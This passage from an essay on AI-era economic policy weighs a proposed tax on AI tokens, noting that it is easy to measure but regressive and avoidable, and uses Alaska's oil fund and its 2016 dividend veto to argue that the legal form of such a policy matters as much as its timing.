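Supporters of the rentier argument think timing matters most. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI systems read and write, and argues that governments must pass it before they lose their reason to care about workers. Such a tax would be easy to measure at large data centers, but it would charge a charity's chatbot as much as a bank's for the same amount of text, and people could avoid it by running AI on their own machines. Alaska's history suggests that the kind of law matters as well as its date. The state constitution protects the fund's principal, and no legislature has spent it. The dividend formula was an ordinary law that survived earlier periods of low oil prices, but a single veto overrode it in 2016.
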